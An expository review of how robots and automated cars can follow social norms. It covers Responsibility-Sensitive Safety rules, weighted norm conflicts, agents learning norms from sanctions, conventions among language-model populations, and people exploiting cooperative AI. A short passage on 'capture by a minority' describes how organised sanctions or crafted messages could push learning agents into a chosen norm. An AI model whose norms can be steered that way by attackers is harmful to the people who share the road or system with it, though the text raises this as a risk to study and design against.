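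Finding a useful law is NP-complete. A proposed law is easy to check, but no known method finds one in every case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of states. The search is hard because the same prohibition can make one plan possible and block another. The proof uses this to encode 3-SAT, the problem of making each variable true or false so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause becomes a step that the agent must get past. For the clause "*x* or *y* or not *z*", the agent can get past by performing the action "*x*", but only if the law prohibits the action "not *x*", and the other two options work similarly. A law that lets the agent get past every step therefore solves the logic problem.

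Designers have to find a useful law only once, so the difficulty of finding it matters less. The problem also becomes tractable if a robot's state divides into a few parts, such as its location and the position of its arm, and only a few laws affect each part. When several laws would be useful, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, recommend one with as few constraints as possible, so that agents can adapt when their abilities or goals change.

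Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that every robot obeys the rules. They leave open how much harm a few disobedient robots could do, which is an urgent question in mixed traffic.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for mixed traffic. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) begin by rejecting crash counts, the usual way of showing that a car is safe. Human driving leads to about one death per million hours, and they think the public will want machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing this by driving would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are less than 1% of that distance.

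RSS does not promise that a car will never crash. A car with others on every side can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. The aim is for the car never to be the cause of a crash, and the rules spell out what "reasonable care" in the law of negligence might mean for a driver. They start from five informal principles:

1. Don't hit anyone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
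4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

For the first principle, the rules need to specify how far behind another car is far enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues work out the worst case they consider reasonable. The front car brakes hard, while the rear car speeds up until it responds and then brakes only moderately. The smallest safe distance is

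*d* = max{0, *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)}

where

- *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* the speed of the front car
- ρ is the rear car's response time
- *a* is the most that the rear car may accelerate during that time
- *b* is the least that the rear car must brake afterwards
- *B* is the most that the front car may brake.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third is the rear car's braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

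Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The response time is 0.5 s, the maximum acceleration is 3 m/s², the minimum braking is 4 m/s² and the maximum braking is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10 + 0.375 = 10.4 metres before it responds, and its speed rises to 21.5 m/s. It then needs 21.5²/8 = 57.8 metres to stop, while the front car needs 20²/16 = 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

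### From a dangerous situation to a responsible party

When the distance falls below this minimum, the situation is dangerous, and both cars must make a "proper response". During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate by more than *a*. It must then brake by at least *b* until the distance is safe again, and if it stops before then, it must stay stopped. The front car must not brake harder than *B*.

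Similar rules cover sideways movement. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways, and the proper response depends on which of these distances became unsafe last. If two cars are side by side and one drifts towards the other, the drifting car must straighten up, but neither has to slow down. At a junction, a car on the road without priority must be able to stop before it enters. The car with priority can drive normally, but it must still brake for a car already stuck in the junction if it has room to do so. If another driver fails to respond properly, a car must also take evasive action when it can do so without breaking its duties to anybody else.

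An agent is responsible for a crash if it did not make the proper response. Responsibility here means fault, not causation, since a car hit from behind contributes to the crash without breaking any rule.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if all road users comply with the rules, there are no collisions. Two cars at a safe distance can't collide without first becoming too close. The formula for safe distance already allows for the worst that either car may do at that moment, so the rear car either restores the distance or stops in time. The same argument then applies from the next safe moment. In heavy traffic, the robot calculates its duty to each other car separately and obeys the strictest limit. This works because the duties never conflict. If cars also had to speed up when someone approached from behind, a car in the middle of a queue might have to accelerate and brake at once.

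Under RSS, Red would be responsible for the crash with Blue, because Red had no priority and entered the junction anyway. Blue would share responsibility only if it could still have braked or swerved safely. This is fairer to Blue than blaming every vehicle that could have stopped. However, the definition applies only to road users, so it doesn't cover the technician who left mud on Red's camera.

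Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, thinks the same reasoning can settle liability, so that whoever broke the principles is liable and a vehicle that respected them is not. This would help manufacturers, which can't easily predict what they will have to pay for. But a legislature could still make someone else pay, such as the registered owner.

### A crash with no clear responsible party

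The RSS paper describes a crash that its definition can't settle. A yellow car is following a red car at a safe distance, and the red car hides a blue car stopped further ahead. At the last moment, the red car swerves around the blue one. The yellow car can't swerve because another car is beside it, so it hits the blue car from behind.

With the numbers used above, the yellow car is 43 metres behind the red one. Suppose the blue car comes into view when the red car, which is 5 metres long, is 5 metres short of it. The yellow car then has 53 metres in which to stop. Even if it doesn't speed up before responding, it needs 60 metres, because it travels 10 before it responds and 50 while braking at 4 m/s². It hits the blue car at about 7.5 m/s (27 km/h).

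The yellow car broke no rule, because RSS allows it to assume that the red car is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front. Without that assumption, every car would have to leave enough room to stop for a stationary obstacle, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would make normal highway driving impossible. The red car did break a rule, but it wasn't in the collision, so they are not sure that anyone can blame it. The proof still holds, because there would have been no crash if the red car had complied. But a crash does not always mean that one of the vehicles that collided was at fault.

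RSS checks each pair of cars separately. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, criticise this because it lets a robot help to cause crashes between other people. For example, a car that keeps braking for no reason may make the car behind it brake too, until a third car runs into the second. Under RSS, the third driver is responsible because they were following too closely, and the first car bears no responsibility.

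They also offer a formal argument. Let D(φ) mean that a car deliberately ensures φ, so that its action guarantees φ and φ was not going to happen anyway. Refraining from φ is then D(¬D(φ)). In their logic, D(¬D(¬D(φ))) is equivalent to D(φ), so refraining from refraining is the same as doing. If RSS allows a car not to refrain from facilitating an accident, it allows the car to facilitate it. The proof covers less than the example, because the first car's braking doesn't guarantee that the third driver will crash, but the objection doesn't depend on the proof. An obvious repair is to count any breach without which the crash would not have happened, even if the car that committed it drove away untouched. Assigning blame would then require comparing several parties' contributions, which a yes-or-no test of compliance can't do.

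### When rules conflict

RSS avoids conflicts between duties because it has only a few, chosen to be compatible. Robots in homes and hospitals have more varied duties, which will sometimes conflict. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) let a robot temporarily suspend a norm but give it a penalty for doing so. The calculation for the truck at the double yellow line used penalties of this kind.

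They write each norm as a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("at all future times") and U ("until") to ordinary logic, and give it a weight. Their example is a vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all the rooms clean | 1 |
| Don't talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Don't get damaged | 200 |
| Don't injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

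The first norm, for example, is G *roomsClean*. At each time step the robot decides whether to keep or suspend each norm, and each suspension adds a penalty equal to the norm's weight. The penalty at step *t* is multiplied by 0.99ᵗ, so later penalties count slightly less. The robot knows how likely each action is to lead to each result, and it looks for the plan with the lowest expected total penalty.

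In one test, the robot finds a puddle that would damage it but will evaporate in three steps. Waiting carries a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97, and vacuuming carries a penalty of 200, so the robot waits and cleans the other room if it needs cleaning. In another test, the robot finds broken glass and can't warn the person, who has a 12.5% chance of walking in at each step. Ignoring the glass for even one step carries a penalty of 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums up the glass even though this damages the robot.

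In the last test, the robot can warn the person, who is probably on the phone. It interrupts the call, at an expected cost of 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96, and then leaves the glass on the floor for good. Because future costs are discounted, a room that stays dirty forever costs only 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and the total of about 104 is less than the 200 for vacuuming. If the discount factor were 0.996 instead of 0.99, the total would be about 254 and the robot would clean up the glass. Few people who set the weights would expect such a small change in the discount factor to change what the robot does.

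The method has other limits, most of which Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge. Somebody has to set the weights in advance. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of norms, because the robot can keep or suspend each one separately. Four norms give 16 combinations at each step, and 20 give more than a million. The person in the tests moves at random, without reacting to the robot, so the method doesn't yet deal with interdependent decisions.

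Weights also change what a breach means. Under RSS, a breach determines who is at fault, but this robot breaks a norm whenever that is the least bad option. An inspector would have to ask whether the weights justified the suspension and whether the weights themselves were sensible. The inspector can at least see which norm the robot suspended and what it would have had to give up to keep that norm.

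### Who chooses the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters of RSS, because these determine what drivers may assume about one another. The choice of values greatly affects the safe distance. The table gives this distance for two cars at the same speed when one assumption changes and the others stay as in the worked example. The last row uses a set of values that Hasuo quotes from another study, with a response time of 0.3 s and a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s².

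| Assumption | At 20 m/s | At 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 43 m | 83 m |
| Rear car must brake by at least 6 m/s² | 24 m | 42 m |
| Response time of 1.5 s | 83 m | 141 m |
| Front car may stop dead | 68 m | 139 m |
| Values quoted by Hasuo | 34 m | 70 m |

Fault can also depend on the parameters. Suppose a loaded van that can't brake harder than 4 m/s² is 43 metres behind a car, both at 20 m/s. A child runs out and the car brakes at 10 m/s². In the formula's worst case, the van hits the car at about 6 m/s. If the regulator has set the maximum braking at 8 m/s², the van kept a safe distance, and the driver who braked for the child is responsible for braking too hard. If the regulator has set it at 10 m/s², the safe distance was 48 metres, and the van is responsible for following too closely.

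No calculation can determine the right limit, because a high limit protects people who have to brake suddenly, while a low one lets more cars use the road. The same problem arises with hidden pedestrians. RSS lets a car assume that nobody will run out from behind a parked vehicle faster than some limit, which may depend on the place. A low limit outside a school puts the risk on the children. Regulators are better placed than manufacturers to set these limits, since manufacturers gain from faster cars and from rules that assign fault to others.

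### When others don't comply

The proof that there will be no accidents assumes that everyone follows RSS. A single robot that follows it among human drivers is guaranteed only that it will not be at fault in an accident, and its passengers may still get hurt.

Other drivers can also make it hard for the robot to do its job. In the worked example, a robot at 30 m/s must leave 83 metres, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that drivers on highways commonly leave much less than 45. Somebody will move into the gap. A driver who cuts in too close has broken the rule, but the robot still has to drop back to restore a safe distance, and then the next car moves in. Mobileye's researchers wanted to avoid this, since one of their aims was to build a car that doesn't confuse other drivers or block traffic. A robot that commits itself to braking by at least 6 m/s² needs only 42 metres, but its emergency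 stops will be rougher and leave less time for anyone following too closely. Designers who use written rules therefore still need to study how people drive, so that they can choose parameters that work in mixed traffic.

### Whether duties can be written down completely

Even short rules leave much unspecified. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translated some of the RSS principles into deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. The temporal logics that engineers normally use are not enough, because in them whatever is necessary is also true, whereas an agent can fail to meet an obligation. They chose a logic from the philosopher John Horty, which represents the future as a branching tree and gives each branch a value. An action is optimal if no other action is better whatever the other agents do. A car ought to ensure something if all its optimal actions guarantee it.

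The translation revealed a gap in the third principle. "Right of way is given, not taken" stops cars from taking priority but doesn't oblige any of them to give it, so cars at a junction could all obey it by waiting for ever. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas add a duty on the whole group to let somebody go. They also reworded their first version of the ban on taking priority, because it would have given a car sliding into the junction on a wet road a duty to make everyone else give way. They left out the fourth and fifth principles as too vague, although the RSS paper defines both mathematically.

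*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) interprets RSS as requiring a car that wants to change lanes not to hold out for a perfect gap. In their 2021 paper, the same researchers interpret RSS as only permitting the car not to hold out. A car that waits too long therefore breaks a rule under the first interpretation but is merely slow under the second. If two careful readings by the same researchers differ on this point, it will not always be possible to infer fault from a breach of the rules.

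Rules also have to work for robots and people that the rule-writers have never met. In *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018) write norms for abstract roles, such as "a buyer must pay a seller", and then map the roles, actions and objects onto real ones. The same rules of football can then apply to robots in a tournament and to children in a meadow who use trees as goalposts. But somebody still has to decide what counts as a goalpost in each new place. For a car, the equivalent might be deciding whether two fallen cones still mark a closed lane.

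The number of driving situations is the largest obstacle. Each RSS rule needs its own conditions and proof, and Hasuo regards a complete list as a very distant goal. Hasuo proposes using the rules as a backstop. A complex controller, which may have learned to drive from examples, normally drives the car. A simple monitor checks whether a safety condition is about to fail, and if so, hands control to a second controller that only carries out the proper response. In situations that no rule covers, the complex controller keeps driving. This seems the most promising use of explicit rules, because designers can combine it with learned behaviour and because an incomplete list still helps. However, the guarantee applies only to the situations on the list.

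### Use on the road

Hasuo reports that by 2022 engineers could use a software library of some RSS rules with driving simulators, and several standards bodies were trying to define where a manufacturer's responsibility ends. Hasuo singles out the work on IEEE 2846, a standard that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published that year. It sets out what kinds of assumptions about other road users a safety model must include, such as how hard they may brake, but it does not require RSS.

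It is unclear how many automated cars on public roads followed RSS or IEEE 2846 in 2025 and 2026. In those years, authorities complained that Waymo cars had made an illegal U-turn and repeatedly entered construction zones. A car can do either without coming dangerously close to anyone, so neither would necessarily breach RSS.

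## Letting norms form through interaction and sanctions

Because nobody can write rules for every situation a robot will meet, some researchers want robots to learn norms as newcomers to a town do, by noticing what people approve of and what they punish. The robots might also help uphold those norms or form new ones among themselves. Sanctions are useful evidence because they help distinguish norms from habits. For example, people complain when someone jumps a queue for ice cream, but not when someone chooses not to buy any.

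### Why selfish robots would destroy trust

Kuipers (2018) argues in *How Can We Trust a Robot?* that robots need norms because people have to be able to trust them. A society gains resources when its members cooperate, but cooperating makes people vulnerable to one another, so they do it only if they trust others not to take advantage. Norms make that trust reasonable. For example, a driver with a green light crosses without slowing down because he can count on strangers on the other road to stop. Without that trust, he would have to plan for every car that might not stop.

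A robot that maximises only its own reward will take advantage of this trust whenever that increases its reward. Kuipers (2023), in *AI and Society*, uses a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as Bicchieri's, except that a player who defects alone gets 5 instead of 4. Two selfish robots both defect and get 1 each, when cooperating would have given them 3 each. In *Trust and Cooperation* (2022), Kuipers warns that widespread use of such decision models could lower trust across society.

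Kuipers accepts that a robot could maximise something better than its own gain. In the example, the designer could add a reward for cooperating and a penalty for defecting. If these total more than 2, cooperating is the best choice whatever the other player does. Kuipers admits that this depends on choosing the right values. If the stakes were ten times higher, the total would have to exceed 20, so a robot with a fixed total of 3 would be trustworthy only when the stakes were low.

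Some game theorists reply that even selfish players will cooperate if they expect to meet again. Kuipers considers this result fragile because it assumes too much about the players' memory and reasoning. It also applies poorly to road junctions, where two drivers who meet will probably never meet again. However, a company with thousands of cars in a city does have a reputation to lose.

The argument shows that robots need norms, but not that they must learn them, since a designer could write the norms in advance. Kuipers wants robots to learn them because the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct is too complicated for short rules. Children start with a few simple rules and refine them through experience, observation and instruction. Robots would have to do the same, though it may be possible to copy what one robot has learned into others.

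Sanctions can have the same effect as a built-in reward for cooperating. If other people impose a penalty of more than 2 on anyone who defects, even a selfish robot will cooperate. But punishing takes effort and may provoke retaliation, so everyone has a reason to leave it to somebody else. The two simulations that started this line of work avoid this problem by rewarding agents for punishing.

### Practice in punishing

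*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) tested whether punishment helps a group learn a useful rule. Each population had 12 agents, which learned by trial and error to gather berries on a small grid, with eight agents on the grid at a time. A berry was worth 4 points, but one kind was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent began to get only 1 point per berry. By then the agent had eaten many other berries, so it was hard to learn which kind was poisonous.

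The agents could also fire a "punishing beam" at one another. In some populations, certain berries were taboo, and an agent that ate one then appeared in a different colour to the other agents. The table shows how this mark changed the payoffs from punishing.

| Agent hit by the beam | Punisher | Punished agent | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |

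Even a correct punishment lowers the group's score by 20 points. A poisoned agent loses 3 points on each berry, so a punishment makes up for the 20 points only if it prevents agents from eating about seven berries while poisoned.

Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. They did learn when the poisonous berry was taboo, and the group earned more in total despite the losses from punishing. Other populations had a second taboo, a "silly rule" against eating a harmless berry. Surprisingly, these populations did even better for part of the training, with a clear lead in the fourth and fifth of ten periods.

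Köster and colleagues argue that a second taboo gives agents more practice at punishing, because chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whatever the offence. Once offenders can expect quick punishment, they learn faster what to avoid. Consistent with this, among 15 populations with one taboo, those that punished more in early training spent less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). With two taboos, the correlation was only −0.39, which could be due to chance.

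The lead was temporary, and the experimenters chose the taboos and set the reward for enforcing them. The result is therefore about how fast agents learn a rule that someone else picked. It also gives designers little reason to burden people with silly rules, since robots can practise in simulation.

### Learning what a group disapproves of

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let the agents settle for themselves what was forbidden. Their method has four parts:

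1. Whenever one agent has the chance to punish another, a public record stores what the first agent saw and whether it punished. Not punishing counts as approval.
2. Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a neural network that looks at a scene and estimates the probability Ψ that the group would disapprove.
3. An agent that punishes somebody gets an extra reward if Ψ is at least 0.5 and a penalty if Ψ is lower. In the main experiments the penalty was twice the reward.
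4. Punishment hurts, so each agent also learns to avoid what the others punish.

They suggest cars could use horns in this way. Every driver within earshot of another has a chance to honk, and dashcams could send a record of each chance, and whether the driver honked, to a database that all the cars can read. Robots could then learn the driving customs of a particular city. Drivers also honk to warn one another, but the researchers think context usually makes the meaning clear.

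They tested the method in two games. In one, 16 agents planted and ate red, green and blue berries. Berries grew faster the more of the field one colour covered, so the group did best by planting a single colour. Half the agents preferred red and half preferred green, and all gained more from eating than from planting. In the other game, the agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. Groups with the classifier earned more on average in both games, over 20 runs of the first and 10 of the second. They punished at least as much as groups without it, so the gain must have come from how they used punishment. Agents that learned only from the sanctions they had seen themselves did less well, but better than agents with no classifier.

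The researchers had to stop the classifier from learning after 50 million steps, because when it kept learning, the group's earnings rose and then fell. This may be because once everyone stops doing a forbidden thing, the classifier gets no new examples of it and loses the ability to recognise it. However, a robot whose classifier has stopped learning can't adapt when people change their norms.

The classifier also exaggerates weak disapproval. Punishments are rare, so the training procedure gives punished and unpunished cases equal total weight. For a perfectly trained classifier, this means that

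Ψ/(1 − Ψ) = (odds of punishment for this behaviour)/(odds of punishment overall)

and Ψ exceeds 0.5 for anything that people punish more often than average. Suppose drivers honk in 1% of all encounters, in 10% of those with a car that is blocking a junction, and in 2% of those with a learner driver. Ψ is then 0.92 for blocking the junction and 0.67 for being a learner. A robot would earn a reward for honking at either, although 98% of the time people leave the learner alone.

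In the berry game, this exaggeration helps by turning a chance pattern into agreement on one colour. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. But in some runs the agents agreed on blue, which none of them preferred.

### Learning norms without punishment

Agents can also learn a norm by noticing when others pass up something they would obviously like, since a norm is a good explanation for that choice. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) built agents that learn this way, assuming that everyone around them follows the same norms while pursuing their own interests.

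For example, suppose a robot starts with a 5% probability that there is a norm against taking apples from a neighbour's land. Without the norm, agents would take an apple half the time they passed, and with it only 5% of the time. Each time somebody passes without taking one, the odds that the norm exists rise by a factor of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. After ten such cases the probability is 97%. If somebody then takes an apple, it falls to 76%.

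In the experiments, a newcomer watched three experienced agents and considered 68 possible norms. It learned most of the real ones within 300 steps, whereas trial-and-error methods need millions. When the others followed five norms, the newcomer identified 83% of them by the end, but only 32% of the norms it had come to believe in were real. For example, the others always cleaned the river before it got very dirty, so the newcomer never saw anyone walking about when it was very dirty and sometimes concluded that this was forbidden. Learning that many false prohibitions would not make a delivery robot harmful, but it would make the robot much less useful.

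Duties were harder to learn than prohibitions. One norm required farmers to pay the agents who cleaned the river, but a farmer had to chase a cleaner to do it and often failed. The newcomer ended up only 40% confident that this duty existed. In another test, where new agents regularly replaced old ones, prohibitions survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the group forgot its duties even with lifespans of 600. Duties that applied to a single role gave newcomers few examples to learn from, and agents that were unsure of a duty often gave up halfway through it, which left even fewer examples.

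Three agents that started with no norms also came to agree on some, many of them useless. None of this involved punishment, because Oldenburg and Tan made compliance one of their agents' goals. They point out that sanctions both provide evidence that a norm exists and give agents a reason to obey it. Designers can often build robots that comply without this incentive, but they can't rely on people to do so.

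### Conventions among language models

More recent work replaces these small networks with large language models, and its clearest results are about conventions. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, put 24 copies of a model in a group and repeatedly paired them at random. Each agent in a pair picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five rounds, and its instructions didn't mention a wider group.

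All four models the researchers tested settled on a single letter, three of them within about 15 rounds per agent. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing among 26 letters.

The groups favoured some letters even when single agents did not. With only Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory picked M 50.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from half. By the third round the figure was 56%, and groups then settled on M more often than on Q. This happened because agents reacted asymmetrically to failure. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. An agent that had played these in the reverse order chose Q next only 45% of the time. Testing one agent at the start would not have revealed this bias. A fleet of robots that all run the same software may develop similar biases, so a manufacturer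 needs to test them together as well as individually.

The researchers also let groups settle on a letter and then added committed agents that always used the other one. The share needed to flip the whole group ranged from 2% (one agent among 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. With these payoffs, an agent gains from switching only if more than half of its partners have switched, so a group that followed the payoffs would have ignored one dissenter. But the models sometimes drifted away from the less favoured letter by themselves, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned it without any committed agents.

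These percentages are a poor guide to today's systems because the four models date from 2023 and 2024 and their results varied greatly. Picking letters also involves no conflict of interest and is easier than inferring an unknown norm, which current models often failed to do in *NormGym*.

### When the norm is a bad one

A norm that forms this way can be stable without being good. Agreement on blue berries is merely wasteful, but Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that in some games their method might produce only harmful or deeply unfair norms. Kuipers concedes that societies whose members trust one another have often treated outsiders badly.

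Sanctions are also weak evidence that somebody has done wrong. According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, much enforcement happens simply because unfamiliar behaviour makes people uncomfortable and therefore less friendly. Someone who crosses the road slowly because of a disability may therefore attract more hostility than average, which is enough for the classifier to treat slow crossing as an offence. A record of honking would also leave out pedestrians' complaints about drivers, since pedestrians can't honk.

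One reply is to consult everyone the norms affect. In *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020) also want software agents to learn from approval and sanctions, but only to find out what people value. The people affected would then negotiate the norms of the whole system, including those who make no decisions in it, such as a patient whom doctors and nurses are transferring. They would also have to choose a standard of fairness, such as the greatest total benefit or the smallest differences between people.

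Another reply is to watch for bad norms and correct them. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Alqithami, 2025) describes software that monitors a group of agents and changes their incentives when a harmful pattern appears. In simulations with up to 100 agents, the software prevented collusion or hoarding in more than 90% of the set-ups tested. However, someone has to define which patterns count as harmful.

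Both replies bring back standards that people set deliberately, which seems right. A robot can learn from sanctions how long drivers in a particular city will wait before they honk, but not whether a slow pedestrian deserves the honking. A written limit therefore has to protect the pedestrian, whatever the record of sanctions shows.

### Capture by a minority

If robots learn from sanctions, people can use sanctions to train them. Residents who don't want robotaxis on their street could honk at every one that passes, until the cars learn to avoid it. Drivers in a hurry could teach robots to give way even when the robots have priority. Ashery and colleagues similarly worry that an attacker could feed software agents messages designed to establish a particular norm.

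Counting people instead of honks would prevent one angry resident from having more influence than anyone else. But it would not stop an organised group, and it requires the database to identify who honked, which many drivers would object to.

A robot fleet can be a committed minority, because its cars all behave the same way and, unless they are still learning, keep doing so whatever other drivers do. Ashery and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which about 25% of a group was enough to overturn a convention among people. The threshold may differ on real roads, but a company could plausibly reach that share of the traffic in a busy district and then change local driving customs without asking anybody.

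### Robots that punish people

In Vinitsky and colleagues' method, agents both learn and enforce norms, and enforcement helps keep the norms in place. If the agents are robots among people, they will punish some of those people.

A driver who honks at a stranger risks an angry response, which discourages honking over trifles. A robot has no such deterrent, so its designer would have to build one in, much as Köster and colleagues did when they penalized their agents for punishing others. Robots would also need to learn local rules about how to punish. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that these "metanorms" vary widely between societies, so a honk that is a mild reminder in one city may be an insult in another.

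Even when a sanction is well judged, it is unclear who gave the robot the right to impose it. People who rebuke a queue-jumper speak for themselves, and the queue-jumper can answer back. A delivery robot that rebukes someone for blocking its way is carrying out a company's policy in the company's own interest. It may do so thousands of times a day, repeating any bias in its judgments across all those encounters. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* raises this concern about language models, whose biased judgments of people's behaviour could shape norms and reinforce existing inequalities.

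The relation is also one-sided, because a person's honking affects a robot only if the designer has programmed it to count honking as a loss. Kuipers observes that, for now, only the people behind a robot care if society excludes it for bad behaviour, and he doubts whether robots will ever be able to take responsibility in that sense.

Defenders can reply that sanctions may be very mild. Köster and colleagues say that the beam in their simulation could stand for criticism or a raised eyebrow. *Punish and Voice* offers some evidence that punishment does more for cooperation when the punisher also states the norm. A robot that says "please leave the ramp clear" barely burdens people and tells them what it expects, so they can disagree. This reply works well for polite requests, but it doesn't justify fines, bad ratings or deliberate obstruction, which need approval from a public authority and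 a way for people to appeal.

A simpler solution is for robots to learn from people's sanctions without imposing any on people. Oldenburg and Tan's agents kept up their prohibitions without punishment, so robots built to comply may not need punishment among themselves. The risk is that people will learn to take advantage of robots that never object.

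## Whether people cooperate with machines that behave well

How well a robot's norms work depends on how people respond to it. A robot that uses joint prediction relies on pedestrians to make room for it. A written priority rule helps a robot only if other drivers let it take its turn, and a robot that never imposes sanctions relies on people not to exploit it. Researchers have tested people's responses mainly in games with small cash prizes. Some of these experiments also examine whether machines change how people treat one another.

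### Expecting cooperation without returning it

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, ran nine experiments in which Americans played against either an anonymous person or an AI agent. In the first four, the agent cooperated as often as people had in the same game, and participants read that its developers wanted it to reason much as people do.

One of these was a Trust game, in which the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and keeping 100 while the first player gets nothing. Each point was worth two cents. When the first player was a person, 75% of second players chose the equal split, but only 34% did when the first player was a machine.

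The table gives the results for all four games. Each group had about 100 people, but in the two groups of second players in the Trust game, only 73 and 77 people got to make a choice.

| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI agent | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI agent to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
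| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

Distrust can't explain the gap, because people expected about as much cooperation from machines as from people. It's also unlikely that they simply wanted to beat the machine. In the Stag Hunt, a player who lets down a cooperative partner gets 50 points instead of 100 but leaves the partner with nothing, and few people did this to either kind of partner.

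The ninth experiment used a new game in which the second player could take a risk purely to be kind to the first. When this kindness came from a person, 43% of first players returned it, compared with 22% when it came from a machine. Each group had only about 50 people. Those who exploited the machine also felt less guilty than those who exploited a person.

In Bicchieri's terms, these players had the empirical expectation that the machine would cooperate, but they apparently did not feel it could expect anything of them. The norms that protect people may therefore not extend to a robot just because it behaves well.

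The evidence is weakest for Chicken, the game most like the junction. The gap there was 13 percentage points and only just significant. When Karpus and colleagues repeated the experiment with 214 people and new descriptions of the agent, more of them cooperated with it. The researchers attribute this partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater caution during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the Trust game, which they repeated with 422 people, exploitation persisted even when participants knew that the agent earned money for an institution. However, no particular person lost anything, whereas a driver who cuts off a robotaxi may also delay a passenger, which could make the driver more considerate.

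### Robots that always give way

The payoffs in the Chicken experiment show what a robot risks by always yielding. Two players who both yield get 70 points each. If only one yields, that player gets 20 and the other gets 100. If neither yields, both get nothing. When the other side yields with probability *p*, a player's expected payoffs are:

- from pushing on: 100*p*
- from yielding: 70*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 50*p*

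A selfish player should therefore push on whenever *p* is above 0.4. Against a robot that always yields, pushing on earns 100 points and yielding earns 70.

Suppose instead that the robot follows a priority rule that favours each side half the time. If the robot always goes when it has priority, a driver who pushes on gets nothing and one who yields gets 20 points. The driver and the robot then average 60 points each, whereas a robot that always yields gets only 20. A clear rule can protect a robot from exploitation without retaliation.

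A safe robot has to yield when somebody takes its right of way. RSS, for example, requires a car to avoid a crash if it can do so safely, even when the other driver is at fault. Drivers who learn this can act as if the robot will always yield in the end.

Sanctions could make up for this. Pushing past a robot that always yields earns 30 points more than yielding to it, so an expected penalty above 30 points, or 60 cents, would remove the temptation. If one offence in ten led to a penalty, each penalty would have to exceed $6. A robot could honk, or give its recordings to the police, who would decide on any fine.

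Most people in the experiment were less selfish than this calculation assumes. The AI agent yielded 69% of the time, so pushing on earned an average of 69 points and yielding earned 54.5, yet 56% of people yielded. But they played only once and could not be sure what the agent would do, whereas a commuter who meets the same company's cars every day can learn how far they will give way. Ophelia Deroy, the senior researcher on the study, warns in LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that automated cars will create traffic jams of their own if nobody lets them join the traffic.

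### Differences between countries

American behaviour may not be typical. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 600 people in Japan played the Trust game or the Prisoner's Dilemma, and compares them with the 604 Americans who had played the same games earlier.

In the Trust game, 66% of Japanese second players cooperated with a person and 56% with a machine, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the figures were 41% and 42%. Japanese players who exploited a machine rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans.

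The researchers conclude that this kind of exploitation is absent in Japan, but the data don't support a claim that strong. Among Japanese players who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 69% cooperated with people and 61% with machines. If the true rate for people is 69%, the confidence interval puts the rate for machines between about 48% and 73%. The data do support the weaker claim that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States.

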